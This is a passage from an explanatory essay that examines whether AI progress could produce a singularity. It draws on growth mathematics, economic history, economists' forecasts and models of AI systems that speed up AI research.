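| 3.5 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | infinite | 64 | 16 |
| 5 | – | 262,144 | 64 |
| 6 | – | about 1.1 billion | 256 |

The three cases are identical for the first three and a half years. After that, the minimum round length turns the explosion into exponential growth, which is very fast if the minimum is one month and much slower if it is six. The minimum round length therefore matters more than whether the original formula goes to infinity.

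Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. Some improvements to AI, such as a successor to today's chip-printing technology, take decades. Better methods for the main phase of training take months. An AI system can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but he expects this to stop yielding improvements soon if the model itself stays the same. He suggests requiring the leading AI companies to report their generation times.

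This argument rests on engineering judgement, since nobody has measured how short the rounds of improvement could become. But it puts the burden of proof on those who predict a literal singularity. They would have to show that every necessary step, including chip manufacturing and experiments, can speed up without limit, because a single step that can't would prevent the singularity.

### What goes to infinity?

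The same growth can also look linear or exponential depending on the scale. Chess programs have improved at a roughly steady pace in Elo, the usual rating system for chess players. An Elo rating is essentially the logarithm of a player's strength, where the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds of one beating the other. The programs' strength has therefore grown roughly exponentially. Both descriptions are valid, so it makes little sense to ask whether machine intelligence is growing exponentially without first choosing a scale.

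A singularity remains after this change of scale, because when a quantity becomes infinite, its logarithm does too, on the same date. Ord's test for a singularity therefore gives the same result for strength as for Elo.

Measuring the same progress on two scales can give different answers when one scale has a maximum. For example, an AI system might make 10 errors in every 100 tasks, and its developers might remove two of those errors each year.

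| Year | Tasks done correctly | Mean number of tasks between failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10 |
| 1 | 92% | 12.5 |
| 2 | 94% | 16.7 |
| 3 | 96% | 25 |
| 4 | 98% | 50 |
| 5 | 100% | infinite |

The percentage of correct answers rises in a straight line, while the mean number of tasks between failures follows a hyperbola with a singularity in year five. All that happens that year is that the system stops making mistakes on this set of tasks. Real systems seldom become perfectly reliable, but it is possible. Ord borrows a distinction from physics to describe such cases. The equations in Karl Schwarzschild's description of a black hole, published in 1916, had a singularity at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that it came only from the coordinates he had used. The singularity at the centre remains in any coordinates.

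Ord applies this to a widely used measure of AI progress. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. Ord considers this somewhat like a time between failures. A model with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of computer work in the test, but it might still learn slowly from new experience or lack creativity, and another system might solve much harder problems with less computing power. A steepening curve of time horizons is good evidence of rapid progress at such work, but extending the curve to infinity would provide no evidence about a superintelligence.

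The choice of scale also affects attempts to detect a coming singularity. Jafari and colleagues propose to use records of test results and computing resources to estimate the returns exponent, which measures how steeply the speed of improvement rises with capability. They correctly prove that capability must become infinite if this exponent stays above some fixed value greater than 1. But records cover only a limited range, and Ord shows that the exponent over a limited range cannot establish whether a singularity will occur, because growth can slow down or speed up later. For example, if capability A grows at a rate of A·log A, there is no singularity, even though the measured exponent is always above 1. It is 1 + 1/log A, or about 1.14 when A is 1,000 and 1.05 when A is a billion.

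The chess example contradicts Jafari and colleagues' further claim that rescaling the individual test scores leaves the exponent unchanged. An exponential rise in strength has an exponent of 1, but the same progress measured in Elo has an exponent of 0.

Even clearly accelerating growth need not produce a singularity. Ord imagines that a measure of AI capability grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third. If the growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, the measure is proportional to e^(0.05t²), where t is time in months, and it remains finite at every t. Kurzweil mistakenly printed a curve of this type in 2001.

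### Why every such curve ends

Physical limits rule out long-run exponential growth as well as hyperbolic growth. Nothing travels faster than light, so the volume that people or machines can reach grows at most with the cube of time. Sandberg points out that their resources must eventually grow no faster than that. Knowledge is also limited, even if it needs few resources, because a finite region can store only a finite amount of information. For one kilogram of matter within a radius of one metre, the limit is about 10⁴³ bits.

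Other limits would probably come first. Ord's list includes the best that silicon chips and neural networks can do, and gaps in the training data, since much of what people know isn't written down. Jafari and colleagues show how the electricity supply sets a limit. Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, so a data centre with a fixed power supply can do only so much computing per second. If that caps the speed of improvement, capability rises at most linearly. Building another power station would raise this limit.

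Ord expects an intelligence explosion to go through several phases. AI capability first grows exponentially at the pace of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, the generation time falls and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once the generation time can't fall any further, growth is exponential again, but at a much faster rate. Finally, capability nears some ceiling and levels off.

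Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Google DeepMind take a similar view in *From AGI to ASI*. They call sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption and write that growth in finite natural systems usually follows an S-curve, slowing well before the singularity. They don't know when growth in AI research would slow, because AI has only just begun to automate that research.

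Limits make a literal infinity impossible, but growth can still be dangerously large before it reaches them. If the hyperbola with exponent 1.1 holds only until t = 9, x has already grown ten-billionfold. Solomonoff calculated that, with spending of ten million dollars a year, the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, would become infinite about 11 years after the machines had matched the people. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean that the equations are breaking down, and concluded only that the community would probably grow at least a hundredfold in those years.

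### A rupture without infinity

A hundredfold increase in the rate of progress would be plenty. Solomonoff asked his readers to imagine the advances of the previous hundred years, including relativity, cars, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, nuclear weapons, lasers and large computers, all arriving in a single year. In Ord's example, the growth curve keeps its shape, but AI makes research ten times as fast. Each year would then bring a decade of progress, and society would have a tenth of the time to respond to each new danger.

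Genewein and colleagues estimate the effect of ordinary exponential growth by multiplying three yearly factors, 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for higher investment and 3 for more efficient algorithms, and rounding the result down to 10. After ten years at that rate, AI developers would have ten billion times as much effective computing power, so a developer that can run one copy of a system today could run more than one for every living person. Investment can't grow that fast for ten years, because it would have to rise about 9,500-fold, to far more than the world economy produces. The researchers also consider a case in which investment doesn't grow. The cost of a given AI task then falls at least fourfold a year, so a job that costs a billion dollars today would cost just under a thousand dollars in ten years.

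Exponential growth in computing power doesn't guarantee equal growth in ability. If each further step in ability requires ten times as much computing, a tenfold increase every year yields only one step a year. So anyone forecasting a singularity has to predict what people could do with the extra computing power, as well as how much of it there will be.

Kelly's complaint about the milestone chart, that it always seems to reach infinity now, also applies to exponential curves on linear axes. *The Singularity Is Always Near*, in The Technium, reproduces charts by Philip Winston in which progress seems to become vertical in 30 years. When Winston extends the curve by another ten years, the part that looked vertical looks flat, and the new end looks vertical.

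Kurzweil agrees that an exponential curve looks the same everywhere, but replies that its effects differ along the way. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 connected computers to 80,000 in three doublings, only a few thousand scientists noticed. Ten years later the network grew from 10 million to 80 million, again in three doublings, and changed the lives of a great many people. Kurzweil is right that exponential growth can bring a turning point in the world, even though Kelly is also right that the curve itself has none. But dating that turning point requires knowledge that isn't in the growth equation, such as what machines must be able to do before they can replace researchers.

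Kendiukhov distinguishes a strong singularity, in which machine intelligence becomes infinite in finite time, from a weak one, in which it only surpasses human intelligence. A weak singularity doesn't even require exponential growth. Sandberg describes a model in which human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises by the same amount every year from a very low level. Suppose that all people fall between 95 and 100 on some scale and that machines start at zero and gain one point a year. The machines would be below everyone for 95 years, and most people would see little reason to pay attention. Over the next five years, the machines would pass everyone without speeding up.

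## Does economic history point to runaway growth?

World population and output grew faster and faster over thousands of years, roughly along a hyperbola, but the acceleration ended in the second half of the twentieth century. Since then, productivity in rich countries has grown more slowly, although they do far more research. AI could restart the acceleration, and how soon depends mainly on how long some essential work still needs people.

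### Infinity on a Friday

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois, published a paper in *Science* called "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They had collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, and fitted this curve to them:

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

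N is the number of people and t is the year. The formula becomes infinite in mid-November 2026, give or take five and a half years. Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) recounts that the exact day was partly a joke, because it was von Foerster's birthday. But the formula fit the population data well, with a typical error of about 7 percent. The three argued that crowding slows the growth of most species, but people can communicate and so cooperate against nature, so a larger population may grow faster.

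| Year | Population by the 1960 formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |
| November 2026 | infinite | 8.3 |

Two years after the paper, the public-health expert Harold Dorn wrote in *Science* that the forecast would prove unreliable in record time, according to HeadTopics' *인공지능 종말론과 교차하는 1960년 인구 특이점 연구* (2026). He was wrong too, since population stayed ahead of the curve for more than thirty years. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that it was still ahead in 1994, halfway to the predicted date.

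The population growth rate had diverged from the formula much earlier. It peaked at a little over 2 percent a year in the 1960s and then fell, while the formula predicted a rise from 1.9 percent in 1975 to 3.7 percent in 2000 and 14 percent in 2020. Women had about five children each in the early 1960s and have about 2.2 now. As countries grew richer, fewer children died, girls stayed in school longer and contraception spread, so parents chose smaller families.

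Von Foerster and his colleagues tested their method on the past. They calculated that Charlemagne, using the figures available in his day, could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They concluded that they could predict it to within ten. But all these tests compared the curve with itself, since the "correct" answer was the date it gave in 1960, so the shrinking errors offer little reassurance. In a retrospective in *Science*, the economist Javier Birchenall argues that the three mistook the conditions of their own time for permanent ones. By his estimate, somebody in 200 BC who extended the trend since the start of farming would have expected today's population by the year 1000.

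### More people, more ideas

The economist Michael Kremer gave the old acceleration an economic explanation in 1993. Any number of people can use an idea once somebody has had it, and a larger population includes more people who might have one. Kremer therefore assumed that technology, A, improves at a percentage rate proportional to population, P:

growth rate of A = g·P

Here g is a constant. With a fixed amount of land, total output is A·P^α, where α is less than 1, so output per person falls as more people share the land. For most of history, people had more surviving children when food was plentiful, until income per person was back at subsistence. Technology that is 1 percent better then supports 1/(1 − α) percent more people, or 3 percent more if α is two thirds. Putting the two steps together gives:

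growth rate of P = g·P/(1 − α)

A growth rate proportional to size produces a hyperbola, so Kremer's two assumptions are enough to explain a curve like the one from 1960.

He also found something like a natural experiment. When the ice age ended, rising seas cut off several populations from one another for about 10,000 years. If more people produce more ideas, the largest region should have made the most progress. By 1500 the Old World had about 4.9 people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.4 and Australia 0.03, and the people of tiny Flinders Island, near Tasmania, had died out. This order fits the prediction, but the comparison covers only a handful of regions, which also differed in climate and in the plants and animals that people could domesticate.

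In Kremer's feedback loop, higher output led to more people, who produced more ideas and so raised output further. The loop broke when people stopped having more children as their incomes rose. For growth to accelerate this way again, something would have to replace those additional people, and AI is the obvious candidate. If companies can spend their income on artificial researchers, higher output will again lead to more researchers producing ideas.

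### Separate eras or one curve?

The economist Robin Hanson reads the same history as a series of eras, each with its own exponential growth rate. In his account, the world economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people hunted, every 900 years when they farmed, and every 15 years after industrialization. Growth became nearly 280 times faster at the first change and 60 times faster at the second. A third change of that size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. The economy had grown a few hundredfold in each era before the next one began, so in 2000 Hanson thought that a new era might start within a century. He rightly called this a weak suggestion, since it rests on only two transitions.

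In 2020, David Roodman, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, built a model that applies a single rule to all of history. In it, people reinvest output in population, capital and technology, and each period brings random shocks whose effects persist. He fitted the model to estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. Output became infinite by 2047 in half of the simulated futures and later in the rest. Roodman didn't believe output could become infinite, and took the result as a sign that the system is unstable. When he added natural resources that production can use up, the simulated economy could also collapse.

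Hanson's reading implies that growth stays at its present rate until something new starts another era, and that output never becomes infinite, whereas Roodman's implies that the economy should already be speeding up.

Nielsen (2017), in *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future*, rejects the idea of separate eras. He divides 1 by the population, which turns a hyperbola into a falling straight line, and finds no bend in the line at the Industrial Revolution. He writes that population and output both began to leave their curves around 1950 but are still close to them. Output can't still be close to its curve, because with the constants he gives, that curve reaches infinity in 1979. His population curve reaches infinity in 2044. Heylighen, in *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, gets a singularity around 2040 from a hyperbolic model of innovation. Of these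 dates, only 1979 and 2026 have arrived, and nothing became infinite in either year.

### What the old figures can bear

Nobody counted the world's people before modern times. In the 2020 essay *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, the researcher Ben Garfinkel argued that the early population figures are too poor to show that growth followed a hyperbola rather than coming in a few separate bursts.

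Estimates of early populations are poor. The published estimates that the US Census Bureau has compiled range from 1 to 10 million people for 10,000 BC, from 170 to 400 million for AD 1, and from 425 to 540 million for 1500. Depending on which estimates are correct, population grew by 0.03 to 0.06 percent a year up to AD 1 and by 0.004 to 0.08 percent a year over the next fifteen centuries. The growth rate might have more than doubled or fallen almost to zero, but hyperbolic growth requires it to have risen. Figures for output are worse, since economists have to estimate output per person as well as population.

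Still, growth has certainly accelerated sharply at least once. An economy that had grown by 2 percent a year since the time of Christ would now be more than a hundred million billion times its original size, so growth at modern rates must be recent. But one break around 1800 fits Hanson's eras as well as it fits a hyperbola, and it can't show that another break is coming.

### The slowdown

The figures for recent decades are much more reliable, and they show growth slowing rather than accelerating. Letters from Prometheus reports that US productivity rose by 112 percent between 1950 and 1984 but by only 73 percent between 1985 and 2019. It rose by 36 percent from 1990 to 2004 and by 18 percent from 2005 to 2019. The essay's claim that growth was slower in the second of any two equal periods is too strong, because growth picked up for some years from the mid-1990s as computers and the internet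 spread. Britain's slowdown was sharper, with output per hour growing by about 2 percent a year before the 2008 financial crisis and by about half a percent a year afterwards.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics revisited* compares Kurzweil's economic claims with US growth from 2002 to 2024 and finds no upward trend, though he had expected one. Growth passed 3.5 percent only in 2004, during a housing boom, and in 2021, after the pandemic recession.

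The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found in 2020 that US research effort had grown 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth had, if anything, fallen. They also found that the number of researchers needed to sustain the steady percentage growth of Moore's law rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, doubling about every ten years. *Summary against the singularity hypothesis* cites the eighteenfold rise to explain why the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that machine intelligence can grow fast enough for a singularity.

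This measure uses percentage growth. Going from 2,000 transistors on a chip to 4,000 counts as much as going from 100 million to 200 million, although the second step adds 50,000 times as many transistors. Research has become vastly more productive if we measure it by the number of transistors added per researcher. But percentages are the right measure here because a singularity requires the percentage growth rate to rise, and even holding it steady has taken more and more researchers. Countries can't keep doubling the number of researchers once their populations stop growing, so without AI, growth will probably slow further.

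AI could supply the missing researchers, but it would face the same difficulty. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* reports that economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas think ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find too.

### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, first circulated in 2015, Nordhaus looked for early signs of an economic singularity. He reasoned that cheaper computing could speed up growth across the whole economy in two ways. Consumers might spend a growing share of their income on information goods, whose production improves fastest. Or firms might replace workers with computers so easily that capital, which people can accumulate without limit, produces most of the output.

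Each route should show up in ordinary economic statistics long before growth explodes. If consumers were shifting towards information goods, the share of spending on those goods would rise even as their prices fell. Nordhaus found no shift on the scale required. If firms were replacing workers, productivity growth would speed up, capital's share of income would rise, and computers and software would make up more of the capital stock. Productivity growth had not sped up, and the other two changes were so slow that Nordhaus put a singularity about a century away even if the trends continued.

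More recent data strengthen the signs that Nordhaus did find. In 2025 labour's share of US business income fell to its lowest level since records began in 1947, so capital's share was at its highest. Companies are also buying more computing equipment than his trends predicted. US productivity growth has recovered too, to about 2 percent a year between late 2019 and 2025 from about 1.5 percent in the previous business cycle, but that only matches its average since the Second World War. The heavy investment reflects what companies expect from AI, while the productivity test measures what the economy has gained from computers so far. Productivity would have to grow by well over 2 percent a year for several years to reverse Nordhaus's result.

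### Why one fast sector isn't enough

Suppose an economy has 100 workers and makes only software and nursing care. At first, each worker can produce one unit of either. People want one unit of software with each unit of care, so 50 workers make software, 50 give care, and the economy produces 50 pairs. Now suppose output per software worker doubles every year while output per nurse stays the same. Each year the economy needs fewer software workers, and those it no longer needs become nurses.

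The last column shows what happens if software can replace care completely, so that two units of software are as good as a pair.

| Year | Software per worker | Workers making software | Pairs produced | Equivalent pairs if software can replace care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 2 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 100 |
| 2 | 4 | 20 | 80 | 200 |
| 3 | 8 | 11.1 | 88.9 | 400 |
| 5 | 32 | 3.0 | 97.0 | 1,600 |
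| 10 | 1,024 | 0.1 | 99.9 | 51,200 |

When people need both software and nursing care, the economy grows by a third in the first year and by 0.1 percent in the tenth, and it can never produce more than 100 pairs of the two. Software is still improving as fast in the tenth year as in the first, but by then almost everyone works in nursing. If software can replace care, the whole economy doubles every year.

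Economists call the first outcome Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who described it in the 1960s. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019) applied his idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* and found that slow, essential tasks could prevent explosive growth even when machines produce many of the ideas.

Real economies lie between the two columns. *Singularity draft review* (2005), John Quiggin's review of Kurzweil's book, explains the choice using the elasticity of demand for computing, which measures how strongly purchases respond to price. If the price halves and people buy three times as much, they spend 50 percent more on computing. Its share of the economy rises, and more and more of the economy grows at the pace of Moore's law. If they buy only one and a half times as much, they spend 25 percent less. The share falls, and computing becomes almost free and matters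 less and less to growth. Steady growth of around 3 percent requires an elasticity very close to 1, which Quiggin called a knife-edge.

He had seen growth jump in one industry, communications, where technical progress ran at 4 or 5 percent a year for decades and then rose to about 70 percent around 1990, when messages became digital. But that jump did not speed up the delivery of his copy of Kurzweil's book, which still took six weeks to arrive from the United States, about as long as a book would have taken by steamship in his great-grandfather's time.

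In *The Singularity has been postponed*, Quiggin (2026) reposted the review in October because he thought it already contained the analysis economists now need for AI. He joked in the subtitle that superhuman AI, like fusion power, is 20 years away. The elasticity argument doesn't support that or any other date, since it concerns how cheap computing affects the economy, not what machines can do. In *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2026), published in November, he described two scenarios. If superintelligent agents are developed, AI will take over the economy. Otherwise, it will transform fields such as coding and mathematics but leave others largely unchanged, and most of the money spent on data centres will be lost. He found the second a bit more plausible but added that nobody can be sure.

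One weakness of the bottleneck argument is that the first column of pairs assumes people will always need nurses in the same proportion. Coey (2025) objects that production methods change in response to incentives, and that a widening gap between sectors gives inventors a strong incentive to find substitutes for the slow one. Baumol's own example was a string quartet, which needs as many players and as much time as it did two centuries ago, but most people who listen to a quartet today hear a recording. So the forecast depends on which tasks will stay hard to substitute and for how long, and we can only partly infer that from past data.

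### What economists expect from AI

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, tried to measure how much these bottlenecks, which they call weak links, have slowed growth. They treat production as a set of essential tasks that either people or machines can do. Since 1950, machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. The main benefit of automation has therefore come from moving tasks from people to machines. If firms had automated no more tasks after 1950, productivity growth in the US private business sector up to 2023 would have been 87 percent lower.

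In the two economists' model, growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075 if automation continues as it has in the past. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, income becomes infinite around 2060. This happens only when machines take over the last tasks, and until then the remaining human work limits output. The economists based their historical estimates partly on ChatGPT's answers about which tasks firms had automated in each year, a measurement they call "heroic".

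In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Ben Moll and Alex Imas (2026) accept that AI's abilities are exploding but consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They ask readers to think first about how large the economy would become. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7 percent a year, while one that grows by 16.6 percent a year is ten times as large after 15 years and a hundred times as large after 30. Explosive growth would require firms to automate quickly across the whole economy, customers to keep spending on what machines make, investors to pay for the expansion, and AI to automate research, all without hackers using AI to destroy much of the gain. Moll and Imas think these conditions are unlikely to all be met at once. They have bet that US growth per person will stay below 15 percent every year through 2033. The bet is safer than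 their forecast, since growth of 12 percent in 2032 would contradict the forecast without losing them the bet.

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) cover a shorter period in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the institute of the AI company Anthropic. They compare three scenarios for 2030, without saying which they expect. In the extreme one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, workers receive 45 percent of all income instead of 60, and unemployment among people in cognitive jobs approaches 20 percent. Charles Jones worked on both this paper and the one with Tonetti, so the difference between their results reflects the assumed speed of automation more than a disagreement about economics. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) differs from Jones mainly in expecting automation to come earlier.

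| Source | Annual growth | When | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti | 2.5% | 2075 | automation continues as in the past |
| Moll and Imas | 4–5% | next 10–15 years | a reasonable baseline |
| Korinek and colleagues | less than half a point extra | 2030 | modest change |
| Korinek and colleagues | 15% | 2030 | extreme change |
| Bayesian Investor | at least 30% | by 2040 | early automation |
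| Jones and Tonetti | infinite | about 2060 | the whole economy automates like the computer industry |

Official forecasts are lower than nearly all of these. The US Congressional Budget Office and the Federal Reserve both projected growth of under 2 percent a year for the next decade in April 2026, according to Faster, Please!'s *AI's phony war?*. That is a sensible default for a government budget, but history is weak evidence for it, because no earlier technology could have taken over most mental work.

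Even perfectly accurate growth figures could fail to show a technological rupture. When a product becomes very cheap, people spend less on it, so it counts for less in measured growth, however much it changes their lives. Software accounts for about 2 percent of US output, so if the slow sectors remain essential, an unlimited supply of today's software would make the country only about 2 percent richer. Trammell argues in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* that a future with slower economic growth could often be more prosperous than one with faster growth.

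AI could become dangerous while the economy is still growing by 2 percent a year. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that weak links delay AI's benefits but may bring its risks forward. Raising output a great deal requires improving nearly every link in the chain, whereas breaking one link can do enormous damage. His example is a criminal using an AI system that is superhuman only at software to attack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

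## Could AI that improves AI cause a singularity?

AI that improves AI could cause a singularity even if Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns is false. A singularity of this kind requires a feedback loop in which each improvement makes the next one come sooner, and that loop could start even after a century of steady growth or no growth. As of late 2026, AI is already speeding up AI research, perhaps twofold at one leading company, but nobody has shown that this speed-up causes enough further speed-up to keep growing.

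### From Good's machine to Chalmers's premises

I. J. Good's 1965 argument needs two premises: people will build a machine that is better than any human at all intellectual work, and designing machines is intellectual work. The machine should then be able to design a better one, and so on.

This gives an endless series of improvements, but they could keep shrinking. The computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) points out in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* that a system could improve itself infinitely often without ever passing a fixed level. If each gain is half the one before, and the first is 10 percent of the starting level, the total gain stays below 20 percent however many generations follow.

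The philosopher David Chalmers tried to close this gap in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He used "AI" for a machine with human-level intelligence, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far above that person as that person is above a mouse. His argument runs:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
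3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore there will be AI++.

Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. Each premise assumes no obstacles, such as a disaster or a decision not to go ahead. None of the premises refers to a growth curve, so the argument would still apply if Moore's law had ended years ago.

Chalmers supports premise 2 by arguing that people will probably build AI with a method they can extend. Human reproduction produces human-level intelligence but can't easily be extended to produce more, whereas programmers can usually improve a program. For premise 3, he adds the assumption missing from Good's argument, that a gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. A machine 10 percent more intelligent than its designer can then design one at least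 10 percent more intelligent than itself. These gains compound, and a hundred 10 percent gains multiply intelligence by nearly 14,000.

### Harder steps and a possible ceiling

Walsh doubts premise 2. Chalmers thought that people who had produced AI by machine learning could probably improve the learning algorithm soon afterwards. Walsh replies that being good at a task is different from being able to get better at it. By 2016 deep learning had greatly improved speech recognition, but every advance in the deep learning algorithms had come from people rather than from speech recognizers. People also find it much easier to learn a new skill than to get better at learning.

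Walsh was right about the systems of 2016, which each did one job. Today's language models write and run experiments on learning algorithms, so the question now is how much of the improvement in those algorithms can come from the models.

Premise 3 has drawn more criticism. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that defenders of the hypothesis predict extraordinary growth without strong enough evidence. Good ideas usually get harder to find as a field matures, and exponential growth in computing power has often brought only steady gains in performance, for example at chess. Walsh cites a similar idea from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who thought a "complexity brake" slows research on the mind because each advance requires more specialized knowledge than the last.

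Chalmers had already argued that small differences in ability can make a large difference to what people design. His example was Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer with a brain only slightly different from an average one. The example is weak support for premise 3, because Turing worked when the field was new and easy discoveries remained. The chess evidence is also weak, because steady gains in chess ratings are exponential gains in the odds of winning. A better reply to Thorstad is that harder problems don't stop the loop if the number of AI researchers grows faster than the difficulty.

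Intelligence may also have a ceiling. Walsh accepts that there is no evidence humans are close to it, but sees none that it is far above us either. I find the first claim more persuasive.

A human brain runs on about 20 watts and has to fit through the birth canal, and a data centre has neither constraint.

Even if AI could not become much more intelligent than humans, its speed could still explode. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) distinguishes this from an explosion of intelligence. If computers ran a virtual society faster and faster, its members would notice nothing, because everything around them would speed up equally, but people outside would soon be unable to follow it. Walsh objects that speed is no substitute for intelligence, since a dog that thinks faster still won't play chess. But human researchers already make discoveries, so doing a thousand years of their ordinary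 work in one year would transform the world without anyone becoming more intelligent.

### When each doubling comes sooner

Charles Jones's equation for the growth of knowledge shows how the number of researchers and the difficulty of the problems pull against each other. Divided by A, which here is the efficiency of AI software, it gives the percentage growth rate:

(dA/dt)/A = δ·L^λ·A^(−β)

L is research labour and δ is its productivity. At λ = 0.8, doubling the number of researchers increases progress by only 74 percent, because they duplicate some of one another's work. If the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of A divides the growth rate by 2^β, because researchers make the easier improvements first.

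If AI systems do all the research, the workforce, L, is computing power, C, times A. With C constant, each doubling of A doubles the workforce, which speeds up research by a factor of 2^λ, but also makes the next doubling 2^β times harder. Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β, so that the returns exponent, r = 1 + λ − β, is above 1.

If λ = 0.8 and β = 0.6, then r = 1.2. Doubling efficiency speeds up research 1.74-fold and makes the next doubling 1.52 times as hard, so each doubling takes only 0.87 times as long as the last. Swapping the two values gives r = 0.8, and each doubling then takes 1.15 times as long as the last. The table gives the total time in years if the first doubling takes one year.

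| Gain in efficiency | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 32-fold | 3.9 | 5 | 6.7 |
| About 1,000-fold | 5.8 | 10 | 20 |
| About 1,000,000-fold | 7.2 | 20 | 101 |
| Infinite | 7.7 | never | never |

The infinity would also require the generation time to shrink to zero, which is very unlikely. The rows above it matter more. In them, a small difference between λ and β determines whether a thousandfold gain takes six years or twenty.

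Growth can be fast even below the threshold if companies keep adding computers. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.8, the equation settles into exponential growth in which A's yearly growth factor is the cube of C's. If computing power rose 2.5-fold a year, about the recent pace of chip sales, efficiency would rise nearly 16-fold a year. This would last only as long as companies could pay for the chips, but a few years of it would change a great deal.

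Ord regards the model as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent, not just more efficient. But he says it might also overstate the gains, because much recent progress has come from training on problems whose answers a computer can check, and even unlimited efficiency might not help much with work that has no such answers.

### Estimates of the returns

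Several papers use the letter r for λ/β instead of 1 + λ − β. Both quantities exceed 1 only when λ exceeds β, but their values generally differ. In the faster example above, λ/β is 1.33, while the returns exponent is 1.2.

Researchers often use this ratio because they can estimate it from history. If A grows at a steady percentage rate while the number of researchers rises, L^λ must grow exactly as fast as A^β. The ratio λ/β is then the number of times A doubled divided by the number of times research effort doubled. Transistors per chip doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort rose eighteenfold, or a little over four doublings, which gives a ratio of about 5. For the whole US economy, estimates by Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors imply a ratio of only about a third. At these ratios, if AI took over the research, the loop would accelerate in chip design but fade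 in the wider economy.

Estimates for software fall on both sides of the threshold. In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated a ratio of about 0.8 from the records of Stockfish, a chess program whose volunteers publicly test each proposed change. For AI research itself, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research group Forethought estimated a median of 1.2 in 2025, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They thought fully automating AI research would probably produce more than three years of progress in one year, but probably not more than ten.

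The range is so wide partly because people disagree about what to count as research effort. Suppose algorithms become three times as efficient every year, which is about 1.6 doublings. If the only input is researchers and their number doubles each year, the ratio is 1.6, well above the threshold. But AI researchers also need computers for their experiments. If the combined input of people and computers quadruples each year, the ratio falls to 0.8.

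### Do experiments set the pace?

A million AI researchers who share a fixed number of chips would spend much of their time waiting for experiments to finish. How much this matters depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments. Economists often describe such a trade-off with this formula:

research speed = (½·L^ρ + ½·E^ρ)^(1/ρ)

L is labour and E is computing power for experiments, both starting at 1. When ρ is negative, each input limits how much the other can speed up research. At ρ = −1, more labour can never make research more than twice as fast with the same computers, so an explosion of AI labour would have little effect. At ρ = −0.2, the limit is 32 times as fast, so the effect would be enormous.

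In 2025 the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this from the spending of four AI companies between 2014 and 2024. They found that labour easily replaced computing under one method, but hardly did when they assumed that useful experiments must grow with the largest models. The answer therefore depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, which the spending data can't show.

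OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs on their own. According to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), the median answers were 40 percent of their team's headcount or 30 percent of its computing power. If they meant it, these answers suggest that they value a given share of computing power more than the same share of colleagues. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) notes that computing power could become a more important constraint as others ease.

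### What AI agents can do

METR has the longest series of measurements. It tracks AI models' time horizons, the length of tasks they complete half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure, using the time that people with relevant expertise took on a large set of mostly software tasks to measure task length. The best model of March 2025 had a time horizon of about an hour. The horizon had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and METR (2026) confirmed this rate with a revised set of tasks.

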